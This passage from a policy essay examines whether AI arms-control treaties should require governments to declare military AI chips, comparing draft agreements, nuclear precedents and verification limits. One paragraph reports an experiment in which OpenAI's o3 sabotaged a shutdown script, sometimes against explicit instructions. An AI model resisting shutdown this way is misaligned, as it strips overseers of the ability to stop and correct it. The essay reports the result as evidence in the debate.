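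A government that refused to join the agreement might also rent chips in Norway. The notes to Article VI acknowledge that the ban on selling chips to non-Parties doesn't stop them from using chips remotely. The CTB would still monitor the data center, and the notes suggest that Parties could ban such rentals if necessary.

The compute-cap treaty is less clear about who must report the chips. Its reference to "locations" suggests that Norway should, and so does the Vienna Convention, under which a treaty normally binds each Party for its whole territory. If Norway hadn't joined, France could say that the chips were outside its territory and belonged to someone else. There might then be no country that had to report them, although the ban on large models would still bind France.

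Under Trager and colleagues' plan, the cloud company would account for its chips to the Norwegian regulator and "track and report when customers are training frontier models". If the French project were military, the plan would not cover it. The company would have to ask the ministry what the project was for, then either trust the answer or investigate a foreign army to check it.

### A military cluster on a base abroad

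Jurisdiction is harder to assign on a base abroad, because the host country usually keeps sovereignty over the land while the visiting army controls the buildings. This problem would arise, for example, if the US Army kept 200 H100s on a base in Germany.

The MIRI agreement can be read as requiring either the United States or Germany to declare a US Army cluster in Germany. Article I requires each Party to prevent superintelligence "within their borders and jurisdictions", which suggests that jurisdiction extends beyond borders. The United States controls its army wherever it is, so on this reading it should declare the cluster. But Appendix D uses the phrase "within its borders", which suggests that Germany should. The agreement is probably best read as making both responsible, but only the United States could file an accurate entry, since Germany may have no right to enter the building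 and count the chips.

A challenge inspection would raise the same problem. Under Article X, "the nation in which the site is present" provides access, so Germany would have 24 hours to open an American military building. The inspectors would need approval from "the Party being inspected", which could mean Germany or the United States. The visit would also count toward the annual limit of 20 challenge inspections on German territory, even though the chips were American.

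If the host country hadn't joined the agreement, only the United States could declare the chips at the base. An American lawyer who took "jurisdiction" to mean territory could then argue that nobody had to declare them. The transfer rules would limit this gap for chips sent to the base after the agreement took effect, because the CTB would have to approve the shipment, but they wouldn't reveal chips that were already there.

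The Chemical Weapons Convention covers this case directly. Each party must declare the chemical weapons it owns or possesses, wherever they are. A host country must also report weapons on its territory that another state owns and keeps at a place under that state's control. Under the same rule in an AI treaty, the United States would file the full entry and Germany would report that the site exists, so each report could be checked against the other.

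The compute-cap treaty is less clear about which country must report the hardware. Its reporting article mentions borders only where it promises a later protocol on outside investigators. The term "self-report" fits the United States better, since Germany might not know how much hardware there is, but one could also argue that Germany must report. Trager and colleagues' plan is clearer. The US Army is building AI for a military purpose under the state's direct authority, so neither country's regulator would ask about it. Only the optional registry of all AI hardware might include the chips.

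### Small systems that add up

Finally, suppose an army has 100 mobile command posts, each with computing power equal to eight H100s and no link to the others. Together they have the capacity of 800 H100s.

The army would have nothing to report under the compute-cap treaty, because scattered systems don't count as a concentration. The treaty also has no rule against splitting up a large cluster to avoid reporting it. Trager and colleagues would exclude the systems as military. In a footnote, they recognize the problem of splitting for civilian data centers and suggest that regulators consider how close together the chips are and how fast their connections are.

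Under the MIRI agreement, small sets of chips can stay undeclared if nobody networks them into a large cluster, moves them around to defeat monitoring or uses them for prohibited training. The command posts meet these conditions in the field. But chips count together if they are "physically co-located", so on a literal reading, three command posts parked in one garage back at base would be a covered cluster. The army would have to declare the garage or park no more than two command posts in each building.

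The separate limit on memory could cover much weaker machines. Nvidia's Jetson AGX Thor, a 2025 computer for robots, has 128 gigabytes of memory but a fraction of an H100's speed. Eleven of them in one building would exceed the 1,280-gigabyte limit if their processors' shared memory counts as "accelerator memory".

Mobile systems also fit badly with the rule that the CTB must approve "any planned transfer of AI chips" in advance. Read literally, the rule would apply whenever an army drove a command post containing AI chips to an exercise. It is more likely meant to cover shipments between owners or data centers, but the draft doesn't define "transfer", and an army would want the definition settled before its government signed.

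The drafters do have a reason to worry about small systems. If the army brought all 100 command posts to one site and connected them with fast enough links, their chips could perform 10²⁴ operations in about 15 days. Connecting them would be a clear violation, but other states might not know the chips existed, because the army would have had no duty to declare them until then.

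## Should governments have to declare their own chips?

Drafters could settle most of these hard cases with clearer wording, but they first have to decide whether governments should declare their chips at all. The case for a duty to declare has four premises:

1. An AI system that is too dangerous for a company to build is also too dangerous for a state to build.
2. If a treaty limits only companies, the work can continue in state laboratories and may move there.
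3. Rival governments won't accept strict limits without some assurance about each other's state projects.
4. Declarations that others can check would provide that assurance.

Opponents dispute each of these points. They also argue that requiring governments to declare their chips would expose military secrets, reward states that lie, weaken the leading state and make any agreement harder to reach.

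### Does it matter who owns the chips?

Scher and colleagues argue that superintelligence would threaten everyone no matter who built it or where, because nobody knows how to make such a system reliably pursue human goals. They think even a 10 percent chance of human extinction would justify a halt. If the builders can't control the system, the danger is much the same whether they work for a company or an army. An army might guard it better, but fewer outsiders would notice if something went wrong.

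Who builds a powerful AI system matters much more if the builder stays in control of it. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, consider an adversary's political goals a bigger problem than the weapons that serve them. They think a powerful system protects the United States and its allies if America controls it, but threatens them if China does. They therefore reject AI arms control altogether and want the United States to develop AI as fast as possible while denying China the chips, software and talent to keep up.

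However, Dodge and Hochberg accept some of the evidence that developers could lose control. They cite a Palisade Research experiment that tested whether AI models would let a script shut them down. OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged the script in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 even when researchers had told it to allow the shutdown. Dodge and Hochberg conclude that any plan to control the spread of AI has to treat the models as possible agents. But if models can resist their owners, American ownership makes them safe only to the extent that Americans can control them, and a race leaves less time to improve that control. The experiment supports the first premise but doesn't prove it, because the setup was contrived and sabotaging a script is far less serious than threatening humanity.

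### Would the work move from companies to the state?

The second premise is a forecast about secret government AI projects. Scher and colleagues write that large secret state-run facilities "likely don't exist today", but that this may change as governments recognize what superintelligence would mean for their power.

The strongest objection to making governments declare their own chips is that they lack the researchers and chips to develop frontier AI. The drafters estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier AI research. A ministry starting from nothing would have to recruit many of them from companies and universities, and other states would probably notice. Companies also own most of the chips.

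But a government could buy a company's data center and keep the same staff under contract instead of starting from nothing. If the treaty covered only companies, the data center would drop off the register once it was sold. Governments' small share of the world's chips doesn't remove the risk, which depends on how many chips go unmonitored, as Scher and colleagues point out.

Nuclear testing is a precedent for countries moving work to where a treaty doesn't apply. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recounts that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete test ban, while the United States wanted seven. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the kind that would have required inspections. Both countries moved their testing underground and continued it until the early 1990s. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive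 fallout but did much less to slow weapons development.

An AI treaty limited to companies might similarly end the commercial race while secret work continued. The comparison isn't exact, because in 1963 both governments already had large test programs to move, whereas they would first have to create AI programs or take them over from companies.

### What would rivals need to know?

Scher and colleagues predict that China and the United States will each assume the other is hiding chips, and they think this suspicion could undermine the whole agreement. They therefore reject a scheme in which owners volunteer their chips for monitoring, arguing that some would refuse and that even those who took part wouldn't trust each other. A register of only company chips would not reduce suspicion about chips held by armies and intelligence services.

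A good objection comes from past arms control agreements, which Chris McGuire reviews in the Council on Foreign Relations' *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China*. McGuire, a former US official who worked on arms control with Russia and AI policy towards China, notes that before 1987, states checked major arms control treaties almost entirely by national technical means. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their most important weapons without inspecting each other's bases, so perhaps satellites and spies would be enough to check an AI treaty too.

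However, satellites could count missile silos, while the estimates described earlier suggest they would miss a ministry's 2,000 chips. This gap matters more when a treaty's limit is stricter. If two governments only wanted warning of training runs that needed 100,000 chips, they might get it from satellites and company reports. To enforce a ban that 2,000 chips can break in a week, they would need to know about army clusters of that size. The third premise therefore holds for the strict limits in the MIRI agreement but not for every possible AI treaty.

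Daley examines an agreement that would be easier to accept than a ban. The United States and China could keep training models of any size, but they would have to declare in advance each run above a threshold and let the other side monitor it. Daley thinks both might want this if neither expected a small lead to last and both feared being surprised by the other. Most of the records would come from laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large clusters. But the duty would apply to "any" run above the threshold on covered chips, which, as worded, seems to include an army's runs.

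### How much can checked declarations prove?

Daley, the chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, says of verification, "We will not prove the negative." Inspectors can confirm that a declared cluster exists, but they can't show that there are no others.

A search that finds no hidden cluster can still make it less likely that one exists. Suppose US officials think there is a 30 percent chance that China is hiding a military cluster, and a year of searching finds nothing. How far their suspicion should fall depends on how good the search was. The figures below are invented and assume that the search produces no false alarms.

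| Chance that a year's search would find a hidden cluster | Remaining chance that one exists after a year without a find |
|---|---|
| 20% | 26% |
| 70% | 11% |
| 90% | 4% |

Declarations narrow the search. Once inspectors know where each chip is supposed to be, they can concentrate on the ones that are missing.

Officials would still have to decide whether 11 percent is low enough. Daley draws on arms control historian Nancy Gallagher, who found that technical evidence limits the reasonable answers but that politicians decide how much risk to accept. In the test-ban debates, opponents pointed out that a cheater could muffle a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. This was physically possible, but it depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Opponents chose the assumptions most favorable to the cheater and argued that any remaining chance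 of hidden tests ruled out a treaty. Someone could make the same argument against an AI treaty, because a determined government can always hide some chips.

Dodge and Hochberg call meaningful verification against an adversary "almost impossible". They note that the same model can write a legal brief and then a phishing campaign without any visible change in inventory. They also argue that neither inspections nor caps would work for computing time, model weights, talent or electricity.

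Dodge and Hochberg are right that counting equipment can't reveal how someone uses a finished model, but inspectors can still count the chips. Their own policy depends on this, since they want export controls to cover even "the chips already in the wild", and the United States could hardly enforce such controls without finding the chips.

The passage cites no technical research on verification. According to a footnote, one author developed the section's ideas in conversation with the AI model Claude 4.7, which then wrote most of the text, and the authors edited it. The claims may still be right, but they need better support than the article gives them. The detailed verification studies discussed earlier found that today's tools are inadequate for secret sites, but that the prospects for verifying data centers within several years are good.

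### Military secrets and targets

The most serious argument against declarations is that information which reassures a rival also helps it. Daley takes this argument from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who used it to explain why arms control is so rare. The problem is worst where permitted and prohibited work share a building, as they do in AI data centers. By monitoring a cluster, a rival could learn how quickly a state can mobilize its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites support military work.

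Daley adds that attempts to solve this problem can make it worse:

1. A government fears espionage, so it restricts what monitors can see.
2. Its rivals become less certain that it is complying.
3. Opponents of the treaty in the rival country use that uncertainty to demand stricter checks.
4. Stricter checks expose more secrets, which increases the original fear.

Better AI would help monitors detect violations, but it would also help them extract secrets from data that looked harmless. Because a rival can store the data, a government has to consider what AI will be able to infer from it in ten years.

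The fear of becoming a target is realistic too. Mahmood (2026) reported in *The AI accord leaves weapons out* that Ukrainian drones had recently hit three data centers belonging to the Russian company Yandex, causing considerable damage to Russia's AI program. Such attacks are a reason not to give an enemy coordinates, but Ukraine found these sites without any AI treaty requiring Russia to declare them. Declarations would add little danger for a large commercial data center, but more for a few thousand chips inside an ordinary building on a base.

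Most of the secrets on Daley's list would leak through records of how the chips were used, and the MIRI register doesn't contain those records. A rival could still learn something from the register's regular updates, for example if a base went from 2,000 chips to 10,000 in one quarter.

Negotiators could reduce the exposure by having each government first declare a national total for its military chips and list the sites later. The total would give an enemy no targets. But inspectors could not check it, so a suspicious rival would gain little until it had the list of sites.

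Under Daley's proposed remedy, which he calls filterability, monitoring equipment would separate the finding on compliance from all other information, and the inspected state could audit what the monitors had collected, kept and disclosed. He admits that nobody knows whether this would work against a hostile state. Recent research has measured and reduced leaks in only six narrow tasks. Even perfect equipment couldn't limit what intelligence agencies learn from other sources, so a government that signed a treaty would have to accept some loss of secrecy.

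### Could a government get away with a false declaration?

The Washington Examiner opinion piece *No to an AI armistice with China* argues that the United States would probably miss Chinese violations. China began breaking up the American spy network there about fifteen years ago, leaving Washington at a severe disadvantage. That matters because finding a cluster too small for satellites to detect would depend heavily on human sources.

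Dodge and Hochberg also argue that the US government would more or less comply, because the rule of law backs treaties there, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that its own members didn't. They compare the Party's expected noncompliance to Germany's evasion of the Versailles Treaty and to Soviet violations during the Cold War.

Anyone who accepts this argument should also reject a treaty limited to companies, because other states would rely on Beijing to enforce that too. The argument therefore applies to AI treaties in general. People who want a treaty despite their distrust have a reason to include government chips, because that is where they would most expect cheating.

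Versailles is also a poor example of undetected lying, and better declarations wouldn't have helped there. Dodge and Hochberg themselves write that the other powers knew about the German violations but lacked the political will to respond.

Their evidence on chip smuggling is more relevant, but it supports both sides. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that reportedly contained restricted Nvidia chips. Reuters reviewed more than fifty public tender documents and found at least eleven Chinese entities seeking access to restricted chips through cloud services. These cases show that people evade export controls and that police and journalists can discover some of the evasion from ordinary records, although nobody knows how many other cases they missed.

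Timing may be a bigger problem than detection. Daley warns that monitors provide information but no warning if they discover a forbidden run only after someone has trained and copied the model. The MIRI agreement is vulnerable to this because, under its deadlines, inspectors might arrive six days after a complaint even if the Executive Council approved the inspection immediately. If the defense ministry with 2,000 undeclared H100s started a run when the complaint arrived, it could pass 10²⁴ FLOP in about 5.8 days, before inspectors arrived.

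Scher and colleagues accept some of this danger in return for keeping today's AI in use. They estimate that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if states instead dismantled all AI chips and the factories that make them. They decided against this and rely on strong verification and a willingness to enforce the rules. Governments could shorten the delay by agreeing to faster inspections of military sites, or by keeping monitoring equipment running in all of them, but either step would require them to give up more secrecy.

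### Should the United States build a longer lead first?

In the autumn of 2026, some Americans argued that Washington should increase its lead in AI before negotiating limits with China. Mahmood wrote that "US policymakers" believed the lead had to grow to as much as two years. But parts of Mahmood's article closely follow the wording of McGuire's September article for the Council on Foreign Relations, the first-hand source for much of the argument. The two-year figure matches McGuire's estimate in an earlier piece, *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, that much tighter export controls could extend the lead from eight months to eighteen or twenty-four. McGuire served under President Biden and now writes in a personal capacity, so neither article is evidence of the Trump administration's policy.

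The argument starts from the history of arms control. The United States agreed to equal limits with the Soviet Union, and later Russia, in treaties such as START and New START, when the two sides were roughly equal in strength. McGuire finds no case in which unequal states regulated a critical technology in a way that ended the leader's overall advantage or held back the weaker state while it was still competing.

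McGuire's main example of a lopsided deal is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, under which the Soviet Union eliminated 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. According to McGuire, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev accepted this because he had concluded that his country could not afford to continue the arms race.

China, by contrast, still believes it can overtake the United States in AI. McGuire therefore wants to close the loopholes in export controls so that China gives up that hope and prefers an early deal to a worse one later. He argues that China would then also be more likely to comply, because it would fear that superior American AI would catch it cheating.

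Others who disagree with McGuire about negotiating concede part of his case. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the disadvantages of the agreement they propose. Daley thinks a country that expected its lead to be decisive and lasting would have little reason to join even an agreement to give warning of large training runs.

The main difficulty with McGuire's plan is the time it would take. Even if Chinese progress stopped completely, the American lead would grow by only one month per month, so extending it from eight months to 24 would take 16 months. If China kept advancing at half the American pace, it would take 32 months. McGuire writes that AI models are doubling in capability every four months. At that rate, American models would become 16 times as capable in 16 months and 256 times as capable in 32. Anyone who fears losing control of AI would see this as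 taking the risk that the agreement was supposed to prevent.

Scher and colleagues add that delay would make an agreement harder to verify. There would be more chips to find, and governments might have built secret facilities by then. Developers might also have trained a model so dangerous that states would need to control AI use as well as training, which would require more invasive checks.

Other American writers draw different conclusions from Chinese resistance. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) thinks China will never accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. He wants the United States to be ready to secure a mutual agreement by threatening to throttle China's progress. McGuire would use similar pressure to convince Beijing that it had lost.

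The Center for American Progress, a liberal US think tank, argued before the September 2026 dialogue that rapid progress and recent incidents with rogue AI made avoiding talks more foolish than trying them. It wanted the two countries to discuss slowing AI development but didn't expect a treaty. That is a reasonable reply to people who oppose talks, but McGuire accepts a dialogue about risks. He doubts that China would agree to limits.

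McGuire's argument also applies more strongly to limits than to declarations, because the United States would still have all of the Pentagon's chips after declaring them. An exchange of inventories might serve his purpose, since Beijing has to see how far behind it is before it gives up. He estimates that China will produce only about 2 percent as much AI computing power this year as American firms. But China would also learn where the American military was weak, which might encourage it to keep trying.

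### Could military disclosure sink a deal on companies?

Defense ministries strongly influence whether their governments sign arms control treaties. If one clause requires them to reveal their chips to a rival, they may oppose the whole treaty, and useful rules for companies could be lost with it. This is a practical argument for starting with civilian AI, and it holds even if every premise in the case for including government chips is true.

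Daley describes how opponents of a treaty could exploit the problem by proposing killer amendments, which look like technical improvements but make agreement impossible. An official who disliked any limit on AI could insist on a complete inventory of Chinese military chips, knowing that China would refuse. People who sincerely wanted the inventory might then vote with those opposed to any treaty.

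But leaving out militaries can also make a treaty fail, because China might not see an American limit as a restraint if it didn't apply to the Pentagon. How much governments need to disclose about their chips therefore depends on what they are agreeing to do. They could agree on common safety tests for commercial chatbots without knowing how many chips each other's militaries have, but they would probably need to know this to agree on a ban on large training runs.

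A treaty could also postpone the military part, as the gradual route in the MIRI agreement does, but the delay could be long. The 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests left out underground ones. Countries did not finish negotiating a comprehensive ban until 1996, and it has still not entered into force.

Technical preparation could begin before governments are ready to agree on a treaty. An international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing methods that became part of the verification system for the comprehensive nuclear test ban. Daley proposes a much faster equivalent for AI, in which government agencies, chip makers, cloud companies and independent scientists would test what monitoring systems detect, what information they leak and how quickly they give warning. These exercises could start within one country or unofficially. A defense ministry could contribute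 a small cluster with nothing secret on it, and would learn what inspections involve before it had to accept them.

### Chinese statements

In the statements that American writers cite in this debate, Chinese officials have warned about military AI but have not said whether governments should declare their chips. Lonergan quotes a 2021 position paper in which the Chinese government recognized that military AI could lead to strategic miscalculation, escalate conflicts and damage global stability. After the September 2026 summit, the government said that AI must stay under human control and that the two countries could jointly prevent its misuse. Beijing could cite either statement in support of limits, but neither mentions an inventory.

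American critics of China disagree about whether it wants international arms control on AI. Dodge and Hochberg write that China strongly prefers it, because China intends to cheat and needs its rivals to slow down. McGuire writes that China regards arms control with extreme skepticism. He describes Chinese military strategists who see it as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and who blame the Soviet Union's concessions for weakening it. Both accounts could be partly right if Beijing likes international talks and institutions but not binding limits on itself. Both come from people who want tougher American policy.

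Some people in China are suspicious too. Sputnik's *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026) reported that Chinese experts believed American calls to slow AI down and to press ahead were both meant to contain China and preserve US technological dominance. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, and the experts were discussing the American debate, not a treaty. Still, officials who shared their view would probably see a demand for an inventory of Chinese military chips as part of the same effort.

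China would find it especially hard to declare its chips. According to Mahmood, most of its AI computing power comes from American chips that it smuggles in or uses remotely. The chips it uses remotely would appear in the host country's register. To declare the smuggled chips, China would have to admit to holding them and give their serial numbers, which the United States could use to trace the sellers. Negotiators might need to offer an amnesty for chips acquired before the treaty, which American supporters of export controls would dislike.

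### Disagreements about facts and about values

Some of these disputes are about facts, and governments could gather much of the evidence before signing anything.

| Question | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|
| Could outsiders find a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips? | Trials in which one agency hides a cluster and another searches for it |
| Can monitors check a secret site without learning its secrets? | Attempts by hostile experts to extract secrets from the monitoring data |
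| Would forbidden work move from companies to ministries? | Government hiring and chip purchases after a country limits its companies |
| Would a longer American lead make China more willing to sign? | China's negotiating position as tighter export controls take effect |

The chance of losing control of a superintelligence is also a factual question, but nobody can test it safely in advance. Experts will probably still disagree about it when governments have to decide.

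Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same estimates. Two officials might agree that a rival has an 11 percent chance of hiding a cluster and that declarations would expose some of their own army's secrets. They could still disagree about whether the exposure is worthwhile, because they give different weight to military secrecy and to preventing a hidden project.

Dodge and Hochberg disagree with the MIRI drafters, Scher and colleagues, partly about priorities. Dodge and Hochberg judge a treaty mainly by whether it keeps the United States ahead of China, while Scher and colleagues would give up the American lead to reduce the risk of extinction. Better evidence about that risk might bring them closer together, but they would still have to decide how much national advantage to give up for a safer world.
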